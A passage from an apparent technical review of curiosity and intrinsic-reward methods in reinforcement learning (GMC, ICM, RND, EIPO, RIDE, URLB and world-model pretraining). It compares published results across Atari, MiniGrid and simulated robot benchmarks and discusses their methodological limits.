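Gradient-Momentum Coupling (GMC) keeps a running average of recent gradients, called the momentum. When there is something to learn, many observations push a weight in the same direction, so its momentum is large. Noise pushes it up one moment and down the next, so the pushes mostly cancel. The reward for an observation is

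intrinsic reward = (1/√d) × sum over all weights of |gradient × momentum / scale|

Here d is the number of weights. The scale is normally the weight's average squared gradient, which keeps a few weights with large gradients from dominating the sum. Because of the absolute value, an observation also counts if it pushes against the current direction.

Suppose the scale is 1 and each update keeps 99.9% of the old momentum. If a weight's gradient is always 1, its momentum and its contribution to the sum both approach 1. If the gradient is 1 or −1 at random, both are typically only about 0.02. A reward based only on the size of the gradient would be the same in both cases.

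Blad and colleagues first tested GMC on an image classifier. At each step, a simple policy chose one of several groups of images, and the classifier trained on an image from that group. In the noise test, four groups had one, two, three and four possible labels, and the program drew a new label at random each time it showed an image. In the curriculum test, each image kept one random label from its group, so the classifier could in principle memorise every label. The table shows the average loss during training on CIFAR-10 photographs, relative to choosing groups uniformly at random. Lower is better, and each figure comes from 20 seeds.

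| Intrinsic reward | Noise test | Curriculum test |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 1.23 | 0.99 |
| Size of the gradient | 1.07 | 1.00 |
| Change in loss | 1.02 | 1.14 |
| GMC | 0.99 | 1.01 |

When the labels were noisy, rewarding prediction error made the policy concentrate on the noisiest group. With GMC, the policy chose all four groups about equally often. This avoided the problem but was hardly better than using no intrinsic reward.

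In the curriculum test, GMC generally had the classifier start with the groups whose loss was falling fastest and postpone the slow ones, whereas prediction error started with the groups with the highest loss. GMC's ordering did not speed up learning on CIFAR-10. On handwritten digits, average loss was 4% lower with GMC than with uniform choice, and 8% lower with prediction error. Graves and colleagues had also found uniform choice hard to beat. Blad and colleagues point out that GMC and the change in loss put the groups in the same order, so the experiments don't test their argument that weights can reveal learning that the loss does not.

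### Why ICM kept turning

Blad and colleagues then used GMC inside ICM. They trained the encoder, inverse model and forward model as usual, but computed the reward from the forward model's gradients instead of its prediction error. They tested this on MiniGrid MultiRoom tasks, where an agent has to open a series of doors to reach a goal in the last room, the only place with an extrinsic reward. The agent sees only a small area in front of it. They trained PPO alone, PPO with ICM, and PPO with ICM and GMC, using 50 seeds for each task.

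With two rooms, PPO succeeded without an intrinsic reward, and ICM finished slightly below it. With three and four rooms, ICM with GMC did best, followed by ordinary ICM. With six rooms, PPO failed and ICM was hardly better, but ICM with GMC learned to reach the goal.

The ICM agent spent the great majority of its steps in the six-room task turning on the spot. When the agent turns, it sees parts of the room that were absent from the previous observation, so the forward model cannot predict them however long it trains. The inverse model makes this worse because turning is easy to recognise from changes in the visible layout, so the features retain the layout, which the forward model can't predict. The prediction error therefore stays high, and the agent keeps being rewarded for turning.

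As this example shows, a restricted view can have the same effect as a noisy television without any randomness. The forward model lacks information that the agent may have seen a few steps earlier, and a model with memory could predict at least the views it had already seen. The result also supports Savinov and colleagues' explanation of why their ICM agent stayed near textured walls.

With 50 seeds, this is stronger evidence than most comparisons in this field, but it comes from one family of small grid worlds. Blad and colleagues gave both intrinsic rewards the same coefficient of 0.0005. The two rewards can have very different scales, so the same coefficient may not give them equal influence on the policy. They corrected for this in the classifier tests by rescaling each reward, but they describe no such rescaling for MultiRoom. A weaker reward for turning would also have left ICM more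 time to cross rooms. The comparison does not include RND or LPM, and Blad and colleagues leave continuous control and visually rich environments for future work.

### The cost of measuring progress

"Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction" and "Exploration by Random Network Distillation" both ruled out learning progress as impractical to compute. Memory is no longer a serious obstacle. The slowly updated average of the model's weights needs only one extra copy of the model, however far back it reaches. LPM's error model can be much smaller than its forward model, and in the MNIST test it had about 8% as many weights.

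Computing time also seems manageable. On one graphics card, PPO alone ran at about 3,000 steps per second in MultiRoom, PPO with ICM at 2,600, and PPO with ICM and GMC at 2,500. Replacing prediction error with GMC therefore slowed training by about 4%, and Blad and colleagues expect a better implementation to remove most of the difference. Hou and colleagues say LPM needs about as much computation as AMA and less than an ensemble, but they give no timings. Unlike RND, LPM also has to train a forward model that outputs whole images.

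But these tests were much smaller than those with RND. MultiRoom ran in 16 parallel copies and LPM's Atari games in 64, compared with up to 1,024 for RND. The old objection that learning progress takes too much computation no longer holds for experiments of moderate size. Nobody has shown that the objection is wrong at the scale of RND's largest runs, though nothing in the newer methods suggests that their computing needs would grow faster than ICM's.

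Measuring small improvements reliably is the harder problem, and faster computers do not solve it. Every method still needs a time scale over which to compare or average. Achiam and Sastry's results changed greatly with the age of the old model, and Kim and colleagues needed a much longer comparison than one update. GMC may be less sensitive to this choice. Blad and colleagues varied the length of its average by a factor of 100 and saw no difference in the classifier's overall loss, but they did not repeat the test with an agent that has to explore.

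## The methods re-run with the same agent and budget

Most of the results so far come from the researchers who invented each method. They chose their own learning algorithm, training length and settings, so a higher score may have little to do with the intrinsic reward. Taïga, Fedus and colleagues removed these differences in *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) by testing each of several bonuses with the same agent. They extended the comparison to 60 Atari games in *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (2021).

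The agent was Rainbow, which combines several improvements to deep Q-learning, such as storing past steps and training more often on those with large errors. Taïga and colleagues trained it for 200 million frames with sticky actions and averaged five runs. They tested ICM, RND, and pseudo-counts from two density models, CTS and PixelCNN. For comparison, they trained one agent with only ε-greedy exploration and another with NoisyNets, which adds noise of adjustable strength to the network's weights. They tuned each bonus on Montezuma's Revenge and kept the same settings for the other games.

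After 200 million frames of Montezuma's Revenge, RND and both pseudo-count methods averaged close to 5,000 points. ICM did only slightly better than the agents without a bonus. So a bonus clearly helped, but RND did not improve on pseudo-counts, which were two years older. A smaller weight for balancing the inverse and forward losses might have improved ICM's score somewhat, because the smallest weight in the search worked best.

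The table shows average scores after 50 million frames, a quarter of the full training. Bellemare and colleagues classified the first seven games as hard to explore, with sparse rewards. The last four count as easy or have frequent rewards.

| Game | ε-greedy | RND | ICM | CTS pseudo-counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 553 | 2,790 | 1,161 | 2,550 |
| Gravitar | 1,148 | 991 | 951 | 636 |
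| Venture | 1,460 | 1,435 | 1,443 | 1,118 |
| Solaris | 2,273 | 2,347 | 2,076 | 1,921 |
| Private Eye | 128 | 320 | 12,156 | 949 |
| Pitfall | −4 | −4 | −13 | −14 |
| Freeway | 33 | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| Asterix | 5,722 | 6,489 | 5,932 | 4,959 |
| Beam Rider | 5,551 | 5,782 | 5,633 | 4,727 |
| Space Invaders | 1,904 | 1,881 | 1,827 | 1,276 |
| Seaquest | 4,916 | 5,037 | 3,332 | 19,228 |

Over the full training, Taïga and colleagues saw no advantage for the bonuses in the other six hard games, and ε-greedy exploration was clearly best in Gravitar. Scores in Venture also depend on the base agent. Without a bonus, Burda and colleagues' PPO agent scored zero there, while Rainbow scored about 1,460 with ε-greedy exploration. Taïga and colleagues suggest that Rainbow's replay of rare but important steps gives it some of the benefit that a weaker agent gets from a bonus.

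ICM's average score of 12,156 in Private Eye is an exception to this pattern. It is far above all the others, but it comes from only five runs, so one or two lucky runs could account for it.

In the easy games, RND and ICM matched ε-greedy exploration over the full training but never beat it. CTS pseudo-counts did worse in all of them except Seaquest. Across all 60 games, each bonus raised the score in a few and lowered it by a similar amount in others, and the gains were not concentrated in the hard games. Only NoisyNets improved on ε-greedy exploration by a significant margin overall.

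Taïga and colleagues then checked whether tuning on Montezuma's Revenge had caused the poor results elsewhere. They retuned CTS and RND on five other games, and the overall pattern of results stayed the same. This was hardly a new test for RND, because the second search produced the same coefficient as the first and they left the predictor's learning rate unchanged.

### How much of RND the test included

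Taïga and colleagues tested RND's bonus without the rest of Burda and colleagues' system, and they acknowledge leaving out techniques that had been critical to RND's performance. Their agent did not have separate value heads for the extrinsic and intrinsic rewards, and it used a discount factor of 0.99, although 0.999 had worked much better for RND's extrinsic reward. It trained for about a tenth as many frames as the original agent.

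This is a fair objection to treating 5,000 points as the limit of what RND can do. It doesn't affect the finding that RND's bonus was no better than pseudo-counts when both used the same agent and budget. Taïga and colleagues expect the missing techniques to help other bonuses too, which is plausible, but their study didn't test it.

Taïga and colleagues also tested training for one billion frames. Only RND continued to improve in Montezuma's Revenge, and no method seemed to benefit in the other hard games. However, they had chosen the settings using runs of 200 million frames, and they say that tuning for the longer runs would probably have raised the scores.

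### When the bonus competes with the task

A bonus can lower the score in an easy game because it changes what the agent maximises. Suppose an agent can earn an extrinsic reward of 1 per step at the top of a map, or an intrinsic reward of 1.2 per step in a corridor where objects appear in new positions every episode. If the intrinsic reward is multiplied by a coefficient of β = 1, the agent does best by staying in the corridor and ignoring the task. With β = 0.5, the corridor is worth 0.6 per step, so the agent does better at the top. But the designer does not know these amounts in advance, and the intrinsic reward changes during training. If it falls to zero, the bias disappears, but by then the agent has used up experience that it could have used to learn the task.

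In *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022) trained PPO with and without RND on 61 Atari games, with at least five seeds per game. The probability that a run with RND scored higher than a run without it was 0.49 (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.52). This supports Taïga and colleagues' result, here with PPO, the learning algorithm that RND's inventors chose. But the measure ignores the size of the difference, so a gain of thousands of points in Montezuma's Revenge counts no more than a tiny loss in another game.

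Their remedy is to allow exploration only if it costs no extrinsic reward:

maximise extrinsic return + intrinsic return, subject to extrinsic return = highest possible extrinsic return

The highest possible extrinsic return is unknown, so their algorithm, Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), estimates it by training a second policy on the extrinsic reward alone. Call this the task policy, and the one that also receives the bonus the exploring policy. The exploring policy maximises

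(1 + α) × extrinsic reward + intrinsic reward

and EIPO adjusts α from time to time:

α ← α − step size × (exploring policy's extrinsic return − task policy's extrinsic return)

If the exploring policy earns 6 points, the task policy earns 10 and the step size is 0.1, α rises by 0.4, so the score counts for more. If the exploring policy earns more than the task policy, α falls and the agent explores more. The two policies take turns playing, and each learns from the other's experience. The task policy can therefore learn to collect a reward that only the exploring policy would have found. The two policies must stay similar, because experience from a very different policy would be a poor guide.

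Chen and colleagues first tested EIPO in a small grid much like the example above. The agent did worse with RND than with the extrinsic reward alone, and it did best with EIPO and RND together. As intended, α fell for about the first 500,000 steps and rose after the agent found the extrinsic reward.

On the Atari games, EIPO with RND had a 0.65 probability of beating PPO alone (interval 0.62 to 0.67). EIPO had a 0.59 probability of beating a version of RND whose bonus shrank on a fixed schedule. Part of the gain over ordinary RND comes from normalising the extrinsic reward, which helped even without EIPO. But only keeping the two policies similar, without the constraint, brought no further improvement, so the constraint itself seems to matter.

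Chen and colleagues also tuned RND's coefficient separately for each game in a selected set. No single value worked well in all of them, and EIPO still did better than the tuned versions. The best coefficient was hard to guess. In James Bond, which is considered easy to explore, an agent with a large intrinsic reward did better than an agent with a small one.

In games where RND already beat PPO, EIPO's score relative to PPO's averaged 436, compared with 385 for RND. The confidence intervals overlap widely (109 to 875 for EIPO and 86 to 757 for RND), so EIPO evidently kept RND's benefit but did not clearly add to it. When Chen and colleagues used ICM as the bonus, EIPO's gains were less consistent. They had reused the starting value and step size of α from the RND experiments, so they could not tell whether ICM or those settings caused the inconsistency.

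### Mazes that change every episode

Montezuma's Revenge has the same rooms in every game, so a room that is new to the agent in one episode is familiar in the next. *RIDE* (Raileanu and Rocktäschel, 2020) tested ICM and RND in procedurally generated MiniGrid mazes, where the layout changes every episode and the agent rarely sees the same state in two episodes.

Their own reward uses features learned by an inverse and a forward model, as ICM does. But it pays for how much the features change from one step to the next, whether or not the forward model predicted the change:

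intrinsic reward = ‖φ(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ)‖ / √(visits to the new state in this episode)

The division stops the agent from collecting the same reward repeatedly by going back and forth between two very different states.

All the agents used the same learning algorithm, IMPALA, with five seeds per task. IMPALA alone learned nothing in these mazes. ICM and RND solved some of the easier ones. In the hardest, they received no extrinsic reward even after more than 100 million frames, while RIDE succeeded.

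Raileanu and Rocktäschel also trained agents without extrinsic reward for 50 million frames in ten-room mazes. The table shows the farthest room each agent reached within a 200-step episode.

| Intrinsic reward | Same maze every time | New maze every time |
|---|---|---|
| RIDE | 10th | 10th |
| Visit counts | 9th | 4th |
| RND | 9th | 3rd |
| ICM | 6th | 2nd |

A new maze is made of familiar parts, so after thousands of mazes, RND's predictor can match the target network's output on almost any arrangement of walls and doors, even in a room the agent has not yet entered in this episode. ICM's forward model likewise learns what usually happens when the agent moves or opens a door. In a large maze task, both rewards fell very low early in training.

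The rewards from ICM and RND also became nearly uniform across actions. In a maze with seven rooms, ICM gave an average reward of 0.0055 for opening a door, 0.0052 for turning and 0.0056 for moving forward. RND's averages were 0.0032, 0.0031 and 0.0026. RIDE gave 0.0490 for opening a door, about seven times as much as for turning. Nearly uniform rewards give an agent little reason to prefer one action over another, although all three agents learned to solve this task.

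The main comparison favours RIDE in one respect, because RIDE counts visits within the episode and the versions of ICM and RND tested there do not. Tests of RIDE's components showed that these counts matter, so its advantage does not come only from rewarding change.

Using the same maze in every episode can make a task much easier. With this change, RND solved one of the difficult tasks, but so did IMPALA without any bonus.

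ICM did much better in the Doom maze where Pathak and colleagues had introduced it. It reached a success rate of 100% after about 60 million frames, while RND, visit counts and IMPALA alone failed with the same amount of training. In the first level of Super Mario, though, the agent trained with ICM's reward added to the extrinsic reward learned more slowly and finished with a lower score than agents trained with the other methods.

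### Implementation choices

Even with the same learning algorithm and task, the result depends on the implementation details of the bonus. *RLeXplore* (Yuan, Castanyer and colleagues, 2024) tested this with eight intrinsic rewards, including ICM and RND. The researchers trained PPO agents on the first level of Super Mario for 10 million steps without extrinsic reward, using five seeds. They used the game's score only to evaluate the agents.

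They started from common settings and changed one thing at a time, keeping the best option before going on to the next:

- **Observation normalisation:** whitening the pixels with a running mean and standard deviation was critical for RND, as Burda and colleagues had argued. ICM did best when the pixels were only divided by 255.
- **Reward normalisation:** scaling each batch of rewards to between 0 and 1 helped most of the methods, but some did better with no normalisation.
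- **Update frequency:** the networks that compute the reward trained on 100%, 50% or 10% of the agent's data. Too little training could greatly reduce performance, but some rewards with a memory of the current episode benefited from slower training.
- **Initial weights:** starting with orthogonal weight matrices helped most methods, including RND.
- **Memory in the policy:** this lowered the performance of several methods but helped RIDE.

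Averaged over all eight rewards, a run with the best settings beat a run with the initial settings 82% of the time. The mean score rose by 66%, and the interquartile mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the runs, rose by 86%. These differences are large enough to reverse many published rankings.

Some of the improvement may be luck, because Yuan and colleagues chose the settings on the same level where they measured the gain. If eight settings were equally good and individual runs varied by 30% of the mean, then with five runs per setting, the best of the eight averages would appear about 19% better than the true mean. The measured improvement was much larger, at 66%, so most of it is probably real.

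The individual recommendations are less reliable than the overall effect. Yuan and colleagues write that training on only 10% of the data can hurt RND, but their list of best settings gives 10% for RND. They also write that ICM can benefit from unnormalised rewards, but in the list they recommend normalising them. Testing one change at a time covers only eight of the 72 possible combinations, so it could easily miss a setting that works well only together with another.

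Yuan and colleagues also tested joint training on intrinsic and extrinsic rewards, using mazes from Procgen. When the agent always faced the same maze, PPO alone never reached the goal. Training on the sum of the two rewards occasionally succeeded, and estimating their returns with two separate value heads worked much better. With 200 different mazes, PPO alone reached the goal half the time, and adding intrinsic rewards did not significantly improve on this, probably because the goal was sometimes close to the start. Burda and colleagues had found no benefit from two value heads alone in Montezuma's Revenge, so whether separate heads help also depends on the task.

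### Why the rankings disagree

More recent comparisons have not produced a consistent order. Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues (2025), in *ARM-FM*, compared ICM, RND and disagreement on DoorKey, a MiniGrid task where the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They added each reward to DQN, an early deep version of Q-learning, using code adapted from RLeXplore. ICM consistently did best across the DoorKey tasks, but they used only three seeds and ran the comparison to choose a baseline for a different method, in which a language model writes intermediate rewards. ICM made no progress on three harder tasks.

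Radji and Maillard (2026), in *Information-Based Exploration via Random Features for Reinforcement Learning*, used 32 seeds, so their averages are about three times as precise as averages over three seeds. They tested their bonus on classic control problems, simulated walking robots, mazes for a moving point, and miniature Atari games. All agents used PPO with separate value networks for the environment's reward and the bonus.

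Their method, RFIG, passes each observation through 1,024 fixed random cosine functions to get a feature vector φ. It keeps a matrix A that records which feature vectors the agent has already seen, and computes

intrinsic reward = ½ log(1 + φᵀA⁻¹φ)

This reward approximates the information gain from an observation under a Bayesian model, without training a network. For a single state whose feature vector has length 1, the reward after n recorded visits is ½ log(1 + 1/(n + 1)). It is 0.35 before the first visit, 0.044 after 10 visits and 0.005 after 100, so it falls faster than 1/√n. To keep the reward from disappearing too soon, Radji and Maillard record only one observation in 16. Burda and colleagues slowed RND's predictor for a similar reason.

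RFIG matched or exceeded RND and did particularly well in the miniature version of Breakout. This is good evidence that a random-feature bonus does not need a trained predictor. The results don't show whether RND is better than ICM, because Radji and Maillard did not test ICM. They also used standard settings for all the methods instead of tuning each one, and left large images for future work.

The table lists the direct comparisons between ICM and RND.

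| Study | Learning algorithm | Task | Seeds | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taïga and colleagues | Rainbow | Montezuma's Revenge | 5 | RND |
| Raileanu and Rocktäschel | IMPALA | Doom maze | 5 | ICM |
| Raileanu and Rocktäschel | IMPALA | new MiniGrid mazes, no extrinsic reward | not stated for the room maps | RND, slightly |
| Castanyer and colleagues | DQN | DoorKey | 3 | ICM |

The two MiniGrid results are compatible. DoorKey has a single door, and its agents also received an extrinsic reward for reaching the goal, so a bonus only has to help them reach the goal a few times. In the ten-room mazes, the bonus was the only reward and had to keep the agent exploring. The learning algorithms also differ. DQN and Rainbow store past steps and can learn from a rare success many times, while IMPALA learns mainly from recent experience, so its agents need to repeat the success sooner.

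The Doom maze and Montezuma's Revenge differ in even more ways, including the learning algorithm, the viewpoint and the tuning. Nobody has varied these one at a time, so the reason for the reversal remains unknown. None of the four comparisons includes a reward for learning progress. The nearest equivalent is VIME, which rewards information gain about the environment's dynamics. Radji and Maillard included it as a baseline, and its results varied widely from task to task.

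## Continuous control with and without pixels

Most of the comparisons so far used games or mazes with a few discrete actions. *URLB* (Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark; Laskin, Yarats and colleagues, 2021) tested the same intrinsic rewards on simulated robots with continuous actions, both from state variables and from pixels. It measures whether an agent learns new tasks faster after exploring without a task, and has become a common test of exploration.

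### Two phases and twelve tasks

The agent first pretrains for up to two million steps with only an intrinsic reward. It then has 100,000 steps of fine-tuning to learn a task from extrinsic reward, keeping its networks but starting with an empty memory of past steps. Laskin and colleagues saved a copy of each agent after 100,000, 500,000, one million and two million steps of pretraining, then fine-tuned every copy, which shows whether longer exploration helps.

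The benchmark has three simulated bodies with four tasks each:

- **Walker:** a two-legged figure that moves in a vertical plane has to stand, walk, run or flip.
- **Quadruped:** a four-legged robot in three dimensions has to stand, walk, run or jump.
- **Jaco:** a robot arm with a three-fingered gripper has to reach one of four targets.

Episodes have a fixed length, so falling over does not end them. This removes the incentive to survive that can make a curious agent look more capable than it is.

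Laskin and colleagues compared eight intrinsic rewards, none of which is based on learning progress. Three are ICM, RND and disagreement among five forward models. APT and ProtoRL reward observations far from their nearest neighbours among earlier ones. SMM, DIAYN and APS train the agent in a set of distinct skills.

All eight methods use the same base agent, which is DDPG when the inputs are state variables and DrQ-v2 when they are pixels. In DDPG, a critic network estimates the return of an action, and the policy, which outputs one vector of motor commands, learns to increase that estimate by following its gradient. DrQ-v2 applies the same algorithm to images and randomly alters the training images. Each method ran with ten random seeds. A score of 100% means that the fine-tuned agent did as well as an expert trained on the task itself for two million steps.

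### Scores after two million steps

The table shows how ICM, RND and disagreement did after the longest pretraining, compared with an agent that had only 100,000 steps of task training. The percentages are Laskin and colleagues' scores divided by the expert scores in *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (Rajeswar, Mazzaglia and colleagues, 2023). The expert scores are the same for both kinds of input.

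| Input and tasks | No pretraining | ICM | RND | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State: walker, walking only | 77% | 73% | 85% | 81% |
| State: quadruped | 28% | 23% | 75% | 75% |
| State: arm | 49% | 59% | 56% | 63% |
| Pixels: walker | 13% | 28% | 31% | 40% |
| Pixels: quadruped | 25% | 36% | 43% | 22% |
| Pixels: arm, two lower targets | 12% | 33% | 22% | 50% |

Pretraining helped most when the quadruped was controlled from state variables, where RND and disagreement nearly tripled the score. ICM lowered it slightly. This is surprising because ICM and disagreement predicted the same state variables with forward models of the same size. The main difference is that ICM rewards the error of one model, while disagreement rewards the variance among the predictions of five. One possible reason for the result is that legs hitting the ground produce movements that a model predicts badly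 however long it trains. The error would then stay high and keep rewarding the agent for thrashing, while the five models' predictions might converge. Laskin and colleagues did not test this.

From pixels, the order on the quadruped is reversed, with ICM doing better than no pretraining and Disagreement doing worse. ICM's inverse model trains an encoder when the input is pixels, but the benchmark feeds state variables directly to the forward model, which leaves the inverse model no features to shape. The results are compatible with Pathak and colleagues' view that inverse features are useful for images, but they can't establish it, because the base agent and the difficulty of the tasks changed too.

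On the walker's walking task, an agent using state variables already reached 77% of the expert's score without pretraining, so pretraining had little room to help. Rewards are frequent in the walker and quadruped tasks, and an agent can learn from them almost at once. Only the arm tasks have sparse rewards, and there the benefit of pretraining with state variables was modest.

### More exploration did not always help

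From pixels, longer pretraining generally raised the scores. These are averages over ten tasks, leaving out the arm's two upper targets:

| Pretraining steps | ICM | RND | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| 100,000 | 23% | 24% | 16% |
| 500,000 | 31% | 29% | 26% |
| 1 million | 34% | 33% | 29% |
| 2 million | 32% | 34% | 35% |

After two million steps, the three methods were within three percentage points of one another. Based on the published standard errors, the difference between ICM and disagreement has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so the ranking is uncertain. Laskin and colleagues name ICM as the leading method from pixels at this stage, while Rajeswar and colleagues name disagreement, which averaged 39% over all twelve tasks. ICM led after 500,000 and one million steps.

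When agents learned from state variables, the effect of longer pretraining depended on the body they controlled. As pretraining increased from 100,000 to two million steps, the quadruped's average rose from 35% to 75% with RND and from 32% to 75% with disagreement, but fell from 30% to 23% with ICM. On the arm, all three methods started at 72% or 73% and dropped to between 56% and 63%. When Laskin and colleagues grouped the methods by type, longer pretraining made no improvement or did harm in 9 of 18 comparisons.

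Longer exploration evidently does not always make a policy a better starting point for fine-tuning. By the end of pretraining, the policy has learned to seek whatever still produces intrinsic reward, and its critic estimates returns unrelated to the new task. Fine-tuning has to undo this within 100,000 steps.

### Pretraining a world model from pixels

Rajeswar and colleagues avoided much of this problem by having the agent carry over a world model. They used DreamerV2, whose world model compresses each image into a short latent state and predicts the next latent state from the current one and the action. The policy trains on 15-step sequences generated by the model. The model's predictions of how the body moves stay useful when the reward changes, because the body is the same in both phases.

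ICM and RND both compute their rewards from an observation, but an imagined latent state has no image. Rajeswar and colleagues therefore trained another network to predict these rewards from latent states. Disagreement does not need this network, since its ensemble can make predictions directly from the imagined state.

The comparison covered random actions and seven intrinsic rewards: ICM, RND, Plan2Explore (disagreement adapted to a world model), APT, DIAYN, APS and Latent Bayesian Surprise (LBS). LBS rewards the agent when a new image greatly changes the model's estimate of the current latent state. This resembles information gain, but it measures a change in the estimate of one state, whereas learning progress measures improvement in the model itself.

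For fine-tuning, they always kept the world model and discarded the critic. They kept the pretrained policy for the walker and the quadruped but not for the arm. Finally, they added a planner, Dyna-MPC. At every step, it simulates hundreds of action sequences, each five steps long, and estimates their returns. It then samples new sequences near the 64 best and repeats the process, 12 times in all.

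The table shows how the average score over the twelve pixel tasks rose with these changes.

| Agent | Intrinsic reward in pretraining | Score |
|---|---|---|
| DrQ-v2 | none | 17.7% |
| DreamerV2 | none | 28.2% |
| DrQ-v2 | disagreement | 39.0% |
| DreamerV2 | disagreement | 76.6% |
| DreamerV2, selective fine-tuning | disagreement | 83.1% |
| DreamerV2, selective fine-tuning and planner | disagreement | 88.9% |
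| DreamerV2, selective fine-tuning and planner | LBS | 93.59% |

The best earlier result was 39.0%, so the total gain is 54.6 points. Changing the agent while keeping disagreement as the reward accounts for about 50 of these points, and replacing disagreement with LBS adds the last 4.7. Rajeswar and colleagues divided their scores by those of a Dreamer expert instead of the original experts, but this makes little difference, since their final scores average about 95% on the original scale.

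Pretraining was essential. Without it, the world model scored only 10.5 points more than DrQ-v2, and pretraining added another 48 points. An agent needs varied experience to learn a good model, but several different rewards can lead it to collect that experience.

The 4.7-point gap between LBS and disagreement is the only exact figure that compares two rewards with everything else equal. Rajeswar and colleagues show the results for ICM and RND in charts and conclude that many of the rewards work well with a world model. They chose LBS because it had done better in some domains of the same benchmark, so its lead may be slightly too large. Their version of ICM had no inverse model and measured the forward model's error in the features of Dreamer's encoder, which learns by reconstructing images.

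Curiosity worked poorly on the arm, where random actions and the skill-learning methods were more effective. The pretrained policy moved the arm far from its starting position, while the targets tended to be closer. When Rajeswar and colleagues made the rewarded area smaller, starting from the pretrained policy did even more harm. An intrinsic reward encourages the agent to visit places it has not seen, which helps with a sparse-reward task only if the goal is in one of them.

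They also tried to find out why some rewards work better. For each of the twelve tasks, they measured how much intrinsic reward an agent would give to expert behaviour and compared this with the agent's score. A negative correlation means that the agent tends to give expert behaviour more intrinsic reward in tasks where it scores lower. The correlation was −0.60 for LBS, −0.54 for ICM, −0.34 for disagreement and −0.03 for RND. Only the LBS correlation was statistically significant (p = 0.04). With four methods tested, at least one p-value that low would occur by chance about 15% of the time, so this is weak evidence at most.

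### Scores in 2026

In the largest recent comparison, *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) tested 24 intrinsic rewards in DreamerV3, the successor of DreamerV2. They pretrained agents for one million steps and tested them on 25 continuous control tasks, using state variables as input. They trained a policy for each task entirely on experience simulated by the world model. With many of the rewards, the agent performed as well as one that had trained on the task itself.

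This test is easier than URLB in one respect. During pretraining, the program recorded the task's extrinsic rewards and trained a network to predict them, although they did not influence exploration. In URLB, the agent gets no information about the task until fine-tuning begins.

The average gains from pretraining over nine test settings were:

- Never Give Up, which combines RND with novelty within the episode: 23.8%
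- RND: 20.1%
- Disagreement: 19.8%
- Forward-model error in the world model's own features: 17.7%
- ICM: 12.8%

The difference between RND and disagreement is negligible. This version of ICM learned features with an inverse model, on top of those of the world model, but did worse than the simpler reward without the inverse-model features. Keller and colleagues conclude that the world model's features were good enough for prediction error. This may not apply to an agent like the one in Doom, which had no world model to supply features.

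The ranking of the methods also depends on the measure. In one test with state variables as input, agents explored while the walker's task was to stand, then had to learn to run. RND led to the highest score after 200,000 steps of practice, while ICM needed the fewest steps to match the performance of an agent without pretraining. Both used a world model that does not reconstruct its observations. When the input was images, curiosity worked best with a world model that reconstructs them.

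On these walker tasks, agents pretrained from images could also match or nearly match agents trained on the task. So the large gap between pixels and state variables in the 2021 results came mostly from a weak base agent. The best pretrained agent reached only 51% of the task-trained agent's score in Craftax, a Minecraft-like game with images and discrete actions that requires gathering materials and combining them in the right order.

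RND is also still used as a component, for example in *AMPED* (2025), a method for learning varied skills. In *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026), RND is one of four methods used to collect the data for a benchmark of 16 image-based control tasks.

### A thousand actions to the goal

The walker and quadruped tasks give frequent rewards, so they don't test whether a bonus helps an agent find a distant reward. McClinton, Levy and Konidaris (2021) tested this in *HAC Explore* with a simulated four-legged ant. In two of their three tasks, an open field and a spiral maze, the ant needed more than 1,000 actions to reach the goal and got no useful extrinsic reward on the way. In the maze, the ant had to walk for about seven and a half minutes to reach the goal.

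In the ant experiment, RND receives only the ant's horizontal position, two numbers, which makes a new place easy to recognise. A position counts as new if the predictor's error exceeds a threshold. Instead of RND's usual reward, the agent receives 0 for reaching a new position and −1 otherwise. The predictor stays fixed for a batch of episodes and then trains in one large update, so the policy has a stable target during each batch, the edge of the explored area.

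An agent with RND and a single policy moved only a short distance from its starting point in both long tasks. With McClinton and colleagues' discount factor of 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away keeps about 0.00004 of its value, so it has almost no effect on the first action the policy learns to take. The difficulty can't have been the images or a failure to recognise new places.

HAC Explore combines the same RND bonus with four levels of policies. The top level picks a location to reach, each middle level divides the route into closer locations, and the bottom level controls the motors. If each level makes six decisions for every one made by the level above, six decisions at the top cover 6⁴ = 1,296 actions, so the top level has to look only a few decisions ahead. This agent was the only one that consistently solved both long tasks. Each experiment had 5 to 10 runs. The hierarchy without RND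 also stayed near the start, so the agent needed both the hierarchy and the bonus.

McClinton and colleagues also tested an earlier method that adds a forward model's error to the reward at every level, much as ICM would. It failed too. Its upper levels proposed locations the lower levels could not reach, apparently because the penalty for such proposals was too small.

In a third task, which took about 125 actions through four rooms, the hierarchy alone learned slightly faster than HAC Explore. When the goal is close, exploring the rest of the map wastes time. The results are good evidence that recognising new places is not enough to reach distant goals, but they apply only to this variant of RND and a base agent much like DDPG. A single policy might have reached more distant goals with a world model or a higher discount factor.

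### When nobody resets the robot

Simulated robots usually return to a starting position after a fixed number of steps, which physical robots can't do instantly. In *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic*, Farrahi and Mahmood (2025) examined what happens without these resets. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a common algorithm for continuous actions, maximises the return plus the policy's entropy, which keeps some randomness in the agent's actions.

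In one of their tasks, an arm with two joints earned 100 points whenever its fingertip stopped at a target, which then moved. SAC learned this well with a reset every 50 steps. Without the resets, which had helped it explore, it failed or learned much more slowly in most of ten runs, because the arm often stayed still or got stuck at the limit of its base joint. In another task, an ant had to run along a corridor, but it tended to come to rest against a wall.

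Farrahi and Mahmood then added RND to SAC. SAC learns from stored steps, and a bonus stored with them would soon be out of date because the predictor keeps improving, so they recalculated the bonus for every batch using the current predictor. They also normalised the observations and the bonus, and tried three values for the bonus's coefficient.

RND recovered the performance lost without resets. A simpler remedy, which makes the policy more random whenever its average reward stops rising, also did so when combined with normalisation inside the networks. In the median run, the policy learned faster with this remedy than with RND on both tasks. None of the methods failed with a hopping robot or a two-legged walker, though these robots still returned to their starting position after a fall.

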